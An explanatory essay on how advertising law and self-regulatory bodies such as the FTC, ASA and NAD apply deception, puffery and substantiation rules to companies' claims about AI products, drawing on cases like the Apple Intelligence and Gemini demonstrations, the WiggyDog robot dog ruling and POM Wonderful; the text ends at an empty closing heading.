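# What advertising regulation teaches about enforcing honesty in AI products

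## Who polices advertising claims, and which AI claims they could police

Advertising laws and industry codes govern what sellers may tell the public about their products. Their main rule is that sellers must not mislead buyers about things that matter to their choices. Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, traces that rule back to fifteenth-century English disputes over undelivered wool and spoiled wine, and sees modern statutes as still requiring sellers to deal honestly and buyers to take reasonable care of their own interests. US state laws prohibit material misrepresentations that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits practices likely to deceive an "average consumer", who is reasonably well-informed and observant.

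Advertising rules cover many of the statements AI companies make about what their products can do and how safe they are. The products also make statements in conversation with users, which are more unusual for an advertising regulator to handle. How far the existing system can police either kind depends a good deal on who runs it, who pays for it and what it can force a company to do.

### Public agencies

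A statutory regulator is a public body whose powers come from legislation. In the United States the main one is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in Section 5 of the FTC Act. Roughly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. The ban covers business conduct generally, not just advertisements, so the FTC can look at a company's statements wherever they appear.

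Taxpayers cover less than a third of the FTC's costs. The agency's budget authority for fiscal year 2025 was $425.7 million, of which $133.7 million came from general funds and $292 million from other collections, according to its *Agency Financial Report 2025*. Those collections are mostly fees that companies pay when they notify the government of a merger, plus some money from the national Do Not Call registry. Congress approved less for 2026, $383.6 million, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026).

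Up to five commissioners run the FTC, and no more than three may belong to one party. Under the law, a president could once remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump removed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and on June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may remove commissioners at will. The commission then had two Republicans and no Democrats, according to the law firm Wiley in *U.S. Supreme Court Allows President to Remove FTC Commissioners* (2026). Godoy (2026) reports in *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* that a nominee who had a Senate hearing on December 1 would be the third Republican. The definition of deception remains the same, but the White House now has more influence over whom the FTC investigates than it had in the previous ninety years.

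The agency's powers come into play in stages, which the FTC (2025) sets out in an outline of its own authority:

1. Staff who suspect deception can send a company a civil investigative demand, which calls for documents, testimony or written answers. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.
2. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they can issue a complaint. The company may then settle by accepting a consent order, which binds it to stated conduct without an admission of liability.
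3. A company that contests the complaint gets a trial before an administrative law judge inside the agency. Either side can appeal to the full Commission, and the company can go on to a federal appeals court.
4. If the company loses, it receives an order to cease and desist. Breaking a final order exposes it to a civil penalty for each violation.

The FTC can also ask a federal court directly for an injunction. Only a court can impose a fine, and for ordinary deception the FTC must usually show that the company violated an earlier order or a specific rule, or knew that the Commission had already condemned the practice. So a first misleading advertisement tends to produce an order about future conduct, and getting money from the company is a separate and harder task.

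Other countries divide these powers differently. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which the Treasury funds, has been able to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law. It can then order compensation and impose fines of up to 10% of global turnover, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. In November 2025 the CMA opened investigations into eight retailers over online pricing and wrote to 100 more businesses. In the EU, each member state puts the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into its own law and chooses who enforces it. Italy chose its competition authority, the AGCM, which can also fine companies by its own decision. Larger companies fund the AGCM through a compulsory contribution. Australia's Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), funded mainly by taxpayers, is closer to the American model because it has to sue and persuade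 a judge to impose a substantial penalty.

### The industry's own regulators

Many advertising disputes never reach a public agency because the industry runs its own regulators. British advertisers, agencies and media owners created the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) in 1961 to write a code, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) to apply it. A sister committee, BCAP, writes the code for television and radio.

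Advertisers pay for the system through a levy of 0.1% on most advertising spending, so a £1,000 poster campaign contributes £1. Media agencies add the levy to their invoices and pass it to separate collecting bodies. According to the ASA's *Our funding*, neither the ASA nor those bodies know who pays, which is meant to stop money from influencing rulings. Google, Meta, TikTok and other platforms contribute directly. The levy is voluntary, but the code also applies to advertisers who don't pay it.

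The ASA Council decides whether an advertisement broke the code. If it did, the ASA asks the advertiser for a written assurance that it will change or withdraw the ad, and passes the case to a compliance team if no assurance comes, as the ASA's *Compliance Procedures* (2025) describe. The ASA cannot compel a change, and its main power is bad publicity, according to Chambers' *Advertising and Marketing 2025* (2025). It cannot impose fines, but it publishes its rulings every week, lists advertisers who keep breaking the rules, and warns media owners about ads they should not carry.

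The National Advertising Division (NAD) does comparable work in the United States, though its cases mostly start with a competitor. The advertising industry founded it in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation, and the non-profit BBB National Programs runs it. A company that thinks a rival's national advertising is false pays a filing fee based on its own revenue, and the advertiser must then prove the claim to NAD. BBB National Programs' *Frequently Asked Questions* allow 20 business days for a dispute about one simple issue and four to six months for an ordinary case. NAD also opens cases from its own monitoring, at no charge to the advertiser. The losing party can seek an appeal before a separate panel, the National Advertising Review Board. Taking part is voluntary, and a decision against an advertiser is not a finding that it broke any law.

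Neither the ASA nor NAD can force a company to comply. Companies do so partly to protect their reputation, and partly because both bodies can refer those that don't to an authority with legal powers. The ASA calls this its legal backstop. When its own sanctions fail, it can refer a misleading advertiser to Trading Standards, the UK's local enforcers of consumer law. The office that handles these referrals can obtain formal undertakings from a trader or prosecute, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament. For broadcast ads the backstop is Ofcom, the communications regulator, which contracted the daily work out to the ASA in 2004 but keeps overall legal responsibility. If a company refuses to take part or rejects NAD's recommendations, NAD sends its file to a government agency, usually the FTC, and announces the referral in a press release.

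The threat has some force because the codes follow the law closely. Mondaq's *Received an adverse ASA decision* notes that a breach of the ASA's codes is probably also a breach of consumer law. An advertiser who defies a ruling is therefore mostly relying on enforcers not having time to act. That became riskier in Britain when the CMA gained its new powers, and the law firm CMS now describes an adverse ASA ruling as a possible first step towards a CMA fine.

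But the body that receives a referral decides for itself what to do with it. According to the ASA's *Trading Standards referrals*, Trading Standards decides independently whether to investigate. The FTC (1984) said similarly in its policy statement on advertising evidence that it "will not necessarily defer" to a self-regulator's finding, and that a favourable finding does not shield a company from prosecution. BBB National Programs says that the FTC gives NAD's referrals priority, but this means only that the FTC will give them attention.

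The ASA's *Self-regulation and co-regulation* reports success "in the overwhelming majority of cases" and says that referral to Trading Standards is rarely necessary. But the ASA is assessing its own system. Referrals might be rare because advertisers fear them and comply, or because the ASA seldom refers advertisers who don't comply.

The other weak point is funding. The ASA says its authority depends on the industry's long-term commitment. In ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*, the ASA's chief executive, Guy Parker, warned that the industry and the platforms could not take the system for granted and had a funding problem to solve in 2026. A levy on advertising spending also suits AI companies poorly, because a company whose chatbot spreads by word of mouth contributes very little to the body that would have to police it.

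### States, competitors and customers

Several other parties can sue a company without waiting for a regulator, and the court's orders are binding. Each US state has a law against deceptive practices, and its attorney general, who is elected in most states, can sue under it at the state's expense. Competitors can sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute. They pay their own lawyers and can win an injunction and damages. Consumers can also sue, individually or in a class action.

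Dickinson attributes most of the deterrence of deception to the threat of such lawsuits and to sellers' concern for their reputations, and treats government enforcement as a supplement for cases where buyers know too little or where suing costs more than it recovers. Dickinson does not measure these effects. AI subscriptions seem to call for government enforcement on both grounds, since a customer who overpaid by $20 a month will not hire a lawyer and may have no way to tell that a product performs worse than its maker said.

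The routes also affect one another. NAD closes a case if the same claims are already before a court, and American class-action lawyers read ASA rulings to find new cases, according to Mondaq.

### Capability claims, output claims and safety claims

Statements about AI reach the public in three main ways, and the regulators' powers fit some of them much better than others.

A **capability claim** is a company's statement about what its AI product can do or how well it does it. The FTC has brought a case against a company for claiming that its conversational AI tool could replace humans. Such claims are ordinary advertising for a new kind of product, and every body described above could take them on. The ASA already applies its codes to ads for AI and says it is considering how consumers understand claims about AI capabilities. Evidence is more likely to be the difficulty. Under BBB National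 Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), NAD may turn away a complaint if it is too technical for NAD to analyse the issues meaningfully. A dispute over how to measure a model's accuracy could come close to that limit, even though NAD has a separate track for complex evidence.

A **safety claim** is a company's statement about the risks of its AI, its safeguards or its safety commitments, such as an announcement that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release. On a product page, this statement is an ordinary advertising claim. Its status is less clear in a technical report written for researchers or governments. NAD's rules cover paid commercial messages that aim to bring about a sale or to persuade an audience of the value of a company or product, and a company could argue that such a report does neither. The FTC has broader authority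 because Section 5 is not limited to advertisements, but it would still have to show that the statement mattered to consumers.

An **output claim** is a factual statement that an AI system makes to a user, such as a chatbot's answer that two medicines are safe to take together. Regulators have barely begun to address output claims. Until recently, the FTC's work on AI dealt largely with capability claims, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). In July 2026, the agency turned to outputs and asked for comments on a draft policy under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's answers for undisclosed ideological ends (FTC, 2026).

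Even that draft addresses outputs indirectly, on the grounds that distorted answers contradict what the company has stated or implied to customers about how well the system works. An answer that is wrong but not distorted by design is a different problem. The draft also offers little precedent. As the law firm BCLP notes in *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026), all but one of the draft's examples are hypothetical, and the only real case is the capability claim about replacing humans.

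More fundamentally, output claims are hard to police because advertising law grew up around fixed messages. A seller writes an advertisement, checks it, publishes it and leaves it in public view, where customers, rivals and regulators can all read the same words. The FTC's rule on evidence depends on that order, since it requires advertisers to have support for their claims before they disseminate them. NAD's definition of national advertising likewise requires a message that reaches a substantial part of the country and whose content the advertiser controls.

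A chatbot composes a new message for each user, in private. Nobody at the company writes or sees the message beforehand, and the next person to ask the same question may get a different answer. Targeted online advertising also means that two people may see quite different ads, and Dickinson describes scams that appear only on the screens of likely victims. But somebody still prepared most of those ads in advance, so a regulator who obtains a copy has the message that consumers saw. A copy of one chatbot conversation shows only what one user read, not what other users read or how often the chatbot gives the same wrong answer.

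## What counts as a claim and when it misleads

Regulators must decide what an advertisement claimed before they can judge whether the claim was true. The first step is often harder, because people infer much that the advertiser never stated. In the United States, the starting point is the Policy Statement on Deception, which the FTC (1983) sent as a letter to a congressional committee. Section 5 bans deceptive practices without defining them, so the commissioners derived a three-part test from the agency's past cases. The test has lasted, although two commissioners dissented.

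### The three elements of deception

The first element is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to find a customer who believed the claim or show that the company meant to fool anyone. A company may leave out facts that buyers would have liked to know, as long as the omission does not leave them with a false belief. For example, offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so a seller who hides that it isn't has deceived the buyer. By that reasoning, a developer could leave out its chatbot's poor arithmetic when selling it as a writing aid, but would have to disclose it when selling the chatbot as a bookkeeper.

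Second, the FTC considers how a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand the message, which protects advertisers from outlandish misreadings. In a 1963 case, the FTC gave the example of an American baker who sells "Danish pastry". A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but the baker does not deceive them by using the name. But a reading can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, and misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough. If an ad has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one.

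When a company aims an ad at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure, so an ad aimed at them has to meet a stricter test. The FTC assumes a more knowledgeable reader for a drug ad aimed at doctors.

The third element is materiality, meaning the claim must be likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does. The FTC rarely has to prove this from scratch, because it presumes materiality for every express claim, for implied claims that the company intended, and for claims about health, safety, cost or a product's central characteristics. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence. Where no presumption applies, the FTC can use a consumer survey or show that the product costs more than a similar one without the advertised feature. The FTC doesn't judge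 whether buyers' preferences are sensible, so a false claim that a toothbrush uses AI can be material even if buyers have no good reason to want that feature.

The FTC added that it thinks carefully before suing over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, since a seller who needs repeat customers has little reason to lie to them. Many AI subscriptions are cheap and renew every month, but a user who asks a chatbot a legal question usually can't tell whether the answer is good.

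### How regulators read an ad

An express claim is one the advertiser states outright, such as "translates 40 languages", and the FTC needs only the text to show that the ad made it. An implied claim is anything else the ad leads reasonable consumers to believe. Listerine's label once had the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line about colds and sore throats. Neither phrase promised to cure colds, but the FTC found that together they conveyed that promise. The FTC therefore judges an ad by its net impression, which is the message of the whole ad, including its pictures, sounds and layout. A federal court described this in 1963 as viewing "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately".

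According to the FTC's *Building a Record on Advertising Meaning and Substantiation*, staff establish an implied claim in the vast majority of cases just by analysing the ad. This method is inexpensive, and courts accept it where the meaning is reasonably clear. The food company Kraft argued unsuccessfully that it violated the First Amendment by discouraging truthful advertising.

When the meaning is less clear, staff look for outside evidence. The company's marketing plans may show what it hoped to convey. An academic expert in marketing can testify about how consumers would read the ad, though the opinion needs support from research or accepted marketing principles. The strongest outside evidence is a copy test, in which researchers show the ad to a sample of suitable consumers, typically in shopping malls, and ask what they took from it. Questioning people immediately gives fuller results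 than waiting a day or more, which mainly measures how memorable the ad was. In the early 2000s, a copy test for an ordinary product cost $20,000 to $50,000, plus the fee for designing the survey.

A case can fail without such evidence. The commissioners once dismissed their own staff's complaint against a seller of unmarked crafts in Alaska, because staff had not shown that shoppers assumed Alaska Natives had made the crafts by hand. AI ads seem likely to raise the same problem. Most people know roughly what mouthwash does, so an official's reading of the label is probably close to the public's. People's ideas of what an "AI assistant" can do vary much more, so a lawyer reading the ad may be guessing at what the public takes it to mean.

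The common defence that the truth was in the small print seldom works, because many reasonable people read the headline and little else. In one case the advertiser's own expert testified that a consumer would spend a few seconds at most on the ads. Small print can still add a minor detail. When Litton, which made microwave ovens, advertised a survey of independent technicians, the FTC accepted the small-print note "Litton and one other brand" because it was of limited relevance. But the FTC rejected a small-print admission that the survey covered only agencies authorised by Litton, because the headline had given a false picture of who took part. Telling customers the truth before they pay may not excuse a false claim that brought them in.

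### The British and European tests

The ASA and European enforcers apply similar tests. Under the CAP Code, the ASA looks at an ad's overall impression and its likely effect on consumers, whatever the advertiser intended. It uses the EU directive's "average consumer" standard, which British law shares. Under the directive, the deception must also be likely to lead the consumer to make a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made. This is close to the FTC's materiality requirement.

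Under the directive, authorities use their own judgement, rather than a statistical test, to decide how the average consumer would react. The directive has no exact counterpart to the FTC's rule about a significant minority, so an ad that misleads one buyer in five is, on paper at least, easier to challenge in the United States. Both systems make allowance for vulnerable groups. The directive covers people whose age, infirmity or credulity makes them easier to mislead, if the trader could have foreseen it. That could matter for AI companion apps, whose makers can reasonably expect some customers to be lonely.

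The CAP Code covers ads but not the products in them, so the ASA cannot comment on what an AI assistant itself does or fails to do, according to the ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*.

### The robot dog ruling

On March 25, 2026 (Osborne Clarke, 2026), the ASA ruled on an ad for a robot dog that had drawn 22 complaints. UAB CommerceCore, trading as WiggyDog, had paid to run the video on Meta in January.

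The video showed puppies climbing out of a toy box, licking someone's hand and wagging their tails. In the voice-over, a grandmother said she had bought the toy, called Wuffy, for her granddaughter Emma, and that it had "completely fooled" a neighbour who was a vet. She said it had "smart technology inside" that recognised Emma's voice, and that it sat on command, walked around the house and wagged its tail "exactly like a real puppy". Three neighbours had supposedly asked where the family adopted it.

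The complainants thought the ad exaggerated how the toy looked and what it could do. WiggyDog did not defend the ad or send any evidence about the toy. It told the ASA that it had stopped running the ad, did not intend to use it again and was reviewing its compliance procedures.

The ASA upheld the complaints. It reasoned that the voice-over would lead consumers to understand that the toy looked and behaved like a real dog, and that the footage, which appeared to show real or AI-generated puppies, gave the same impression. WiggyDog had not shown that this was true, so the ad broke the code's rules on misleading advertising, substantiation and exaggeration. The ASA told the company not to run the ad again, and not to exaggerate in future by stating or implying that its products looked or behaved like a real dog.

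Once the ASA had decided what the ad conveyed, WiggyDog had to prove it was true, so the ASA did not have to examine the toy or work out how the company had made the footage. The ASA also took a grandmother's statement, "It's like having a real puppy", literally. The line might pass as harmless exaggeration on its own, but here it appeared with pictures of puppies and a list of abilities.

The ban had little practical effect because the ad had already gone. STV News' *‘Robot puppy’ Facebook ad banned as customers report being misled* reports that ITV News found other products with similar AI videos, and customers who had received something very different from what they ordered.

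### Features that are missing or late

The ASA's general guidance, *AI as a marketing term*, tells advertisers not to claim AI where there is none, exaggerate what it can do, or say without good evidence that it beats a non-AI product. A company cannot say a product contains AI just because it used an AI tool to develop it. If a claim holds only for certain users or circumstances, the ad has to make that clear. An advertiser whose product fails cannot blame the outside developer or plead that it doesn't understand the technology.

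The easiest case is a product with no AI in it. In 2026 Cox Media Group and two marketing firms agreed to pay $930,000 to settle FTC allegations about an "AI-powered" service (Simpson Thacher, *The Ad Standard*, 2026). They had told small businesses that the service could listen to conversations near people's smart devices and target ads accordingly, with those people's consent. The FTC alleged that the companies were just reselling email lists from data brokers, and that nobody had opted in. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, points out that business buyers like these are common in the FTC's recent AI cases, and that the same standards apply when the buyer is a business.

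Advertising can also mislead when the product does contain AI. NAD accepted the express claim that the Tiny Traveler baby monitor was "AI-Powered" because the camera had an AI chip in it, according to BBB National Programs (2025). NAD also checked whether the advertised benefits came from the AI, according to the law firm Kelley Drye in *NAD Examines AI Claims* (2026). In the company's tests, the monitor was about 89% accurate at detecting laughter and 78% at detecting crying, but NAD thought the testing too limited to support the claims. It also objected to wording that implied the monitor could ensure a baby's safety, when it could only alert a parent.

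The term "AI" often gives the buyer very little information. The ASA's *‘AI’ as a Marketing Term* (2024) found about 16,000 different paid ads using the term between July and September 2024. In those for established consumer products, such as phones and televisions, about 70% of the claims were general ones like "AI laptops", with no explanation of why AI should matter to the buyer. Under the FTC's test, even these general claims are express claims, and so presumptively material.

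A claim can also mislead about when a feature will be available. Apple announced in June 2024 that a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence would come with the iPhone 16, which went on sale that September. The first features did not arrive until late October. Image generation and a link to ChatGPT followed on December 11, a feature that prioritizes important notifications came on March 31, 2025, and the improved Siri assistant had still not appeared by April. Yet Apple's web page had "Available Now" at the top, with all of these features below it.

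Apple argued that a footnote led readers to a notice at the bottom of the page: "Some features will become available in software updates in the coming months." It had also published press releases and a support page that listed what was ready. The National Advertising Division (NAD) rejected this defence in *Apple Intelligence* (2025). The notice was small and far from the claims, and the claims did not link to the other pages. The notice and the other pages also contradicted the headline. NAD held that if a product is only partly available, the main claim has to include that fact.

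NAD did accept Apple's later fix for Siri, which was to state in bold under each claim that the feature was still in development. Apple disagreed with some of the findings but agreed to follow them. NAD issued its decision ten days after Apple released the notification feature, so only the Siri features were still missing.

### Staged demonstrations

Apple also withdrew a commercial that showed the new Siri at work, so NAD never ruled on whether it was misleading. Much the same had happened with Google, which introduced its Gemini model in December 2023 with a video in which Gemini seemed to watch a person's hands, recognise drawings and gestures, and reply aloud. According to Assembly Magazine, which cites Bloomberg, Google had shown the model still images and typed its prompts, then edited the best exchanges together with a synthetic voice.

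The video opened with the disclosure "Sequences shortened throughout", and its description mentioned reduced delays, but viewers had to click "more" to see that mention (Mon, 2024, *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*). Viewers could not have learned from these disclosures that Gemini had not been watching live video. NAD asked whether the video accurately depicted Gemini's performance and speed. Google then unlisted it, leaving it viewable beside a blog post on how the company had made it, and NAD closed the inquiry without a finding, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024).

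So two of the best-known AI demonstrations led to no ruling on what makes a demonstration fair. NAD generally requires demonstrations to be truthful and supported by reliable testing. That rule is easier to apply to a vacuum cleaner, which works the same way each time, than to a model that may answer well once and badly the next time. An unedited recording of a real success can still mislead if the success took twenty attempts, because viewers will probably assume it is typical. According to Fleischaker, one of the recurring faults NAD has identified is demonstrations that imply a level of performance the AI cannot consistently deliver.

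### Where puffery ends

Puffery is praise that ordinary consumers do not take seriously or expect anyone to prove. The FTC generally does not pursue it, and the EU directive permits exaggeration not meant literally. The ASA once allowed a car insurance ad to say that the product "really solves your problems". It suggests that vague promises that an AI assistant will boost productivity may be acceptable too. But if the ad shows the assistant doing something specific, such as calculating the nutrients in a meal from a photo, the advertiser needs evidence.

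Context can turn praise into a factual claim. A company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" told the FTC this was puffery. The FTC agreed that people use "miracle" loosely, but found that, alongside the ad's other gross exaggerations, the phrase made consumers more likely to believe the antenna was better than others.

"Expert-level" usually counts as a factual claim, even if the company calls it an opinion, because the FTC treats an opinion as a statement of fact if people would reasonably take it as one. "Expert-level legal advice" implies a comparison with lawyers that can be tested. The FTC brought a similar case against DoNotPay, alleging that the company never tested whether the "robot lawyer" it advertised performed as well as a human one. The phrase is harder to judge when no field is named. Applied to a general chatbot, "expert-level" could be empty praise or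 a claim about every subject at once.

"Our most capable model" is an even harder case. NAD has recently asked for evidence when a company claims to beat its rivals, even in vague terms. Nanit called its product the "smartest baby monitor", partly because of its AI features. NAD recommended dropping the claim because Nanit could not show why its monitor was the smartest, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Smart Baby Monitor Challenged Messages Not Conveyed* (2026). NAD took the same view of "industry-leading capabilities and reliability" in an ad for a fall-detection system, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026).

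"Our most capable model" compares a model only with the same company's other models, and does not specify what it is more capable of. A software developer who has just read a table of test results will probably take the phrase to mean that the new model scored higher than the old ones, while someone who sees it in an app store may gather only that the model is new and good. If the model is better at programming but worse at translation, the claim could mislead a translator who pays extra for it. The safest reading is that a claim stops being puffery when a reasonable buyer would expect the company to have results to support it, which is probably the case when a company charges more for its "most capable" model.

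Puffery relies on common knowledge. People laugh off a promise that a coffee will change their life because they know what coffee does. Far fewer know what current AI can do, and it improves so quickly that a boast that was absurd two years ago may be accurate today. The public's familiarity with a product is one factor the FTC considers, which is a reason to give AI companies less room for exaggeration than coffee sellers. NAD's decisions lean that way, but a court could disagree. Companies can fairly object that they cannot test every adjective, and that "smart" now names a type of product as much as it praises one. NAD left Nanit free to make truthful claims about its "smart" features.

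## The duty to hold evidence before making a claim

A seller who makes a factual claim, rather than just praising a product, must have evidence for it before the ad runs. Lawyers call this evidence substantiation, and the duty to hold it is separate from the duty to tell the truth. Suppose a company advertises that its rope holds 200 kilograms without testing it, and a test a month later shows that it does. The claim was true, but under American law the company broke the rule when it published the ad.

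The FTC adopted the rule that advertisers must hold evidence before making a claim in 1972, in a case about a sunburn remedy. Its reasoning was mostly about who should bear the risk while nobody knows whether a claim is true. The rule may still seem harsh on a company whose claim turned out to be right.

### From Pfizer to the 1984 policy statement

The drug company Pfizer advertised on television that its sunburn product, Un-Burn, "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast". FTC staff charged Pfizer with deception and unfairness because it had no well-controlled scientific tests to support those claims. According to a 1973 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, Pfizer had tested the product's safety on animals and people, injected the active ingredient into guinea pigs, and found that doctors had used the ingredients on sunburn for at least fifty years. It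 had not tested whether Un-Burn relieved pain in people.

The commissioners held that an advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for a claim before making it, even if the claim is true. They did not require scientific tests for every claim. Without the rule, they reasoned, buyers cannot choose sensibly between products and have to spend their own money to find out which ones work. The commissioners put that risk on the manufacturer, who can test a product once on behalf of every buyer. They also thought unchecked claims were unfair to competitors, who could lose customers because of them.

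The FTC had come close to this position in the 1963 case with the Danish pastry example, which was about an inflatable swimming aid that supposedly made its wearer "unsinkable". The commissioners remarked that advertisers probably had a duty to make reasonable inquiries before making any claim that could injure someone if it was false. *Pfizer* extended the duty to claims that could only cost people money.

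Hobbs, an attorney who helped draft the *Pfizer* opinion, recalls that it shifted the burden of proof in false advertising cases "in a major and lasting way". To prove that a sunburn cream does not work, the FTC might have to commission its own trials. After *Pfizer*, it could instead ask for the company's evidence and show that it was inadequate.

Congress may not have intended to require advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* argues that Congress expected the legality of an ad to depend on whether it was true. Senator Wheeler, who co-wrote the law that extended the FTC's powers to consumer protection, said during the debates that a manufacturer who honestly thought his rayon was the best in the world would ordinarily have nothing to fear. Federal courts have nonetheless enforced the reasonable-basis requirement for decades.

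The FTC later added deception as a second legal ground. In its *Thompson Medical Co* complaint, about an arthritis cream called Aspercreme, staff alleged that the company had no reasonable basis for its claims and that it had led consumers to believe it had one. The FTC explained the reasoning behind the second allegation, the deception charge, in its 1984 policy statement.

### Why an unsupported claim deceives

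The FTC's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A company that makes an objective claim about a product also tells consumers, expressly or by implication, that it has a reasonable basis for the claim.
2. This matters to consumers, who would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had no such basis.
3. A company without a reasonable basis has therefore misled consumers about something material, which is deception under Section 5.

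On this view, the rope company truthfully told buyers that the rope holds 200 kilograms, but falsely implied that it had grounds for saying so.

The first premise is easier to doubt. The FTC "assumes" that consumers expect an ordinary claim to have a reasonable basis, unless there is evidence that they expect something else. It did not survey them to find out. The assumption seems fair for claims buyers can't check, such as those about a sunburn cream, because the main reason to believe the seller is that the seller is in a position to know. It is less convincing for a claim that a pen writes smoothly, which anyone can test in the shop. But false claims of that kind do little damage, and the FTC rarely pursues them.

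The company must also "possess and rely upon" its evidence, so a favourable study that nobody consulted before writing the ad does not count. The duty covers implied claims too. The FTC accepts that companies are unlikely to collect proof for messages they don't think they are sending, but it expects them to foresee how a reasonable person might read the ad.

### How much evidence is enough

If an ad doesn't indicate how much evidence the company has, the FTC weighs six factors. It looks at the type of claim and the type of product, because a safety claim about a dangerous product needs more evidence than a claim about how well a harmless one performs. According to *Pfizer*, only scientific or medical tests would be enough for some hazardous products, while a review of the trade literature or the judgement of an experienced expert might be enough for others. The FTC also weighs the consequences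 if the claim is false against the benefits to consumers if it is true and the cost of developing the evidence. The last factor is how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable.

*In Defense of the Pfizer Factors* (Beales, Muris and Pitofsky, 2012) treats the question of how much evidence to require as a comparison between the mistake of allowing a false claim and the mistake of prohibiting a true one. A company should have strong evidence before claiming that its app recognises the signs of a heart attack, because if the claim is false, a user whom the app reassures may not call an ambulance. If a company falsely claims that its app sorts holiday photos by location, users lose a few minutes, so routine testing is probably enough.

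The test is flexible but hard to predict. Its six factors have no fixed weights, and *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* points out that a company and the FTC could both apply them and reach opposite results. The standard can also be much stricter than "reasonable basis" suggests. The commissioners used these factors to decide that the makers of Aspercreme needed two well-controlled clinical tests.

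A company that advertises its proof, with phrases like "tests prove" or "doctors recommend", must have at least the proof it advertises. *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (Srinivasan, 2015) explains that the FTC distinguishes an efficacy claim, that a product works, from an establishment claim, that science has shown it works. A company that cites a particular kind of study must have that kind of study. If it uses a vaguer phrase, like "medically proven", or pictures that suggest scientific backing, it needs enough evidence to satisfy scientists in the relevant field. The FTC generally does not apply the six factors to establishment claims, so the company can't argue that proof would have cost too much.

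### Evidence that arrives later

Evidence that a company gathers after publishing an ad does not undo the violation, but the FTC may consider it for limited purposes. Before issuing a complaint, the FTC can consider whether the claim turned out to be true, and it says that suing over a true claim is "often inappropriate" given its limited resources. It can also use later research to judge whether an apparent flaw in the company's original evidence mattered in practice. If the company loses its case, later evidence that the claim is true may persuade the FTC to impose a narrower order. When the FTC charges that a claim is false rather than unsupported, these limits don't apply and the date of the evidence makes no difference.

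So the FTC would probably never contact the rope company. In practice the rule is most useful against claims that are doubtful or false but expensive to disprove. It also prohibits a company from advertising first and testing only if somebody asks. That is awkward for software companies, which often launch a feature and then measure how well it works as customers use it.

### Pomegranate juice and randomised trials

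The best-known modern test of the doctrine involved POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice and supplements. The company, its owners and a sister company had spent more than $35 million on over a hundred studies. In ads between 2003 and 2010, POM cited some of that research to suggest that its products could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction.

POM based its heart disease claims on a study of 19 patients with narrowed arteries in the neck. Ten drank the juice for a year, and a measure of plaque in their arteries fell by up to 30%, while it rose by 9% in the nine who didn't drink it. Two larger trials, with 73 and 289 patients, then found no significant difference between the juice and a placebo. POM delayed publication of the larger one. In 2008 and 2009 it ran a $1 million campaign that featured the 30% figure and mentioned neither trial.

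The study on erectile dysfunction gave 53 men two questionnaires. On the validated one, the juice did no better than a placebo (p = 0.72, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 72% of the time). POM advertised the result from the other, a single unvalidated question on which the juice fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058, when the threshold is 0.05).

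In January 2013 the FTC found 36 of POM's ads and promotional items deceptive. It also prohibited POM from claiming that any food, drug or supplement treats or prevents a disease unless the company had two randomised controlled trials, which assign people by chance to either the product or a comparison group.

POM appealed, and in January 2015 a federal appeals court upheld most of the decision. Medical experts had testified that only randomised trials can show that a food causes a reduction in disease. POM's prostate cancer study, which had no comparison group, helps explain why. A marker of tumour growth slowed in the 46 patients who drank the juice, but all of them had already had cancer treatment, and the marker commonly slows after surgery or radiation even without the juice.

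POM objected that trials of food are too expensive. Srinivasan, the judge who wrote the opinion, replied that a company without a trial can make a more modest claim if it clearly discloses the limits of its evidence. POM had called some of its studies "promising" or "preliminary", but the FTC thought those words made the results sound favorable without warning consumers about their limits. The FTC indicated that calling the evidence "inconclusive" might have been enough.

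The court did reject the demand for a second trial. The First Amendment protects advertising that is not misleading, so the FTC had to show a "reasonable fit" between its order and the aim of preventing deception. Srinivasan imagined a large, perfectly conducted trial that every expert regarded as conclusive. Under the order, POM could not have advertised the result unless it called the evidence inconclusive, which would have been misleading. The FTC's own experts had also testified that one trial could be enough for two of the three diseases. The court therefore reduced the requirement to one trial, but left the FTC free to require two where it can justify that.

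The ruling requires a randomised trial only for unqualified claims that a product treats or prevents a disease. The FTC expressly left open what proof a company needs for a general claim about nutrition.

### Britain and Australia

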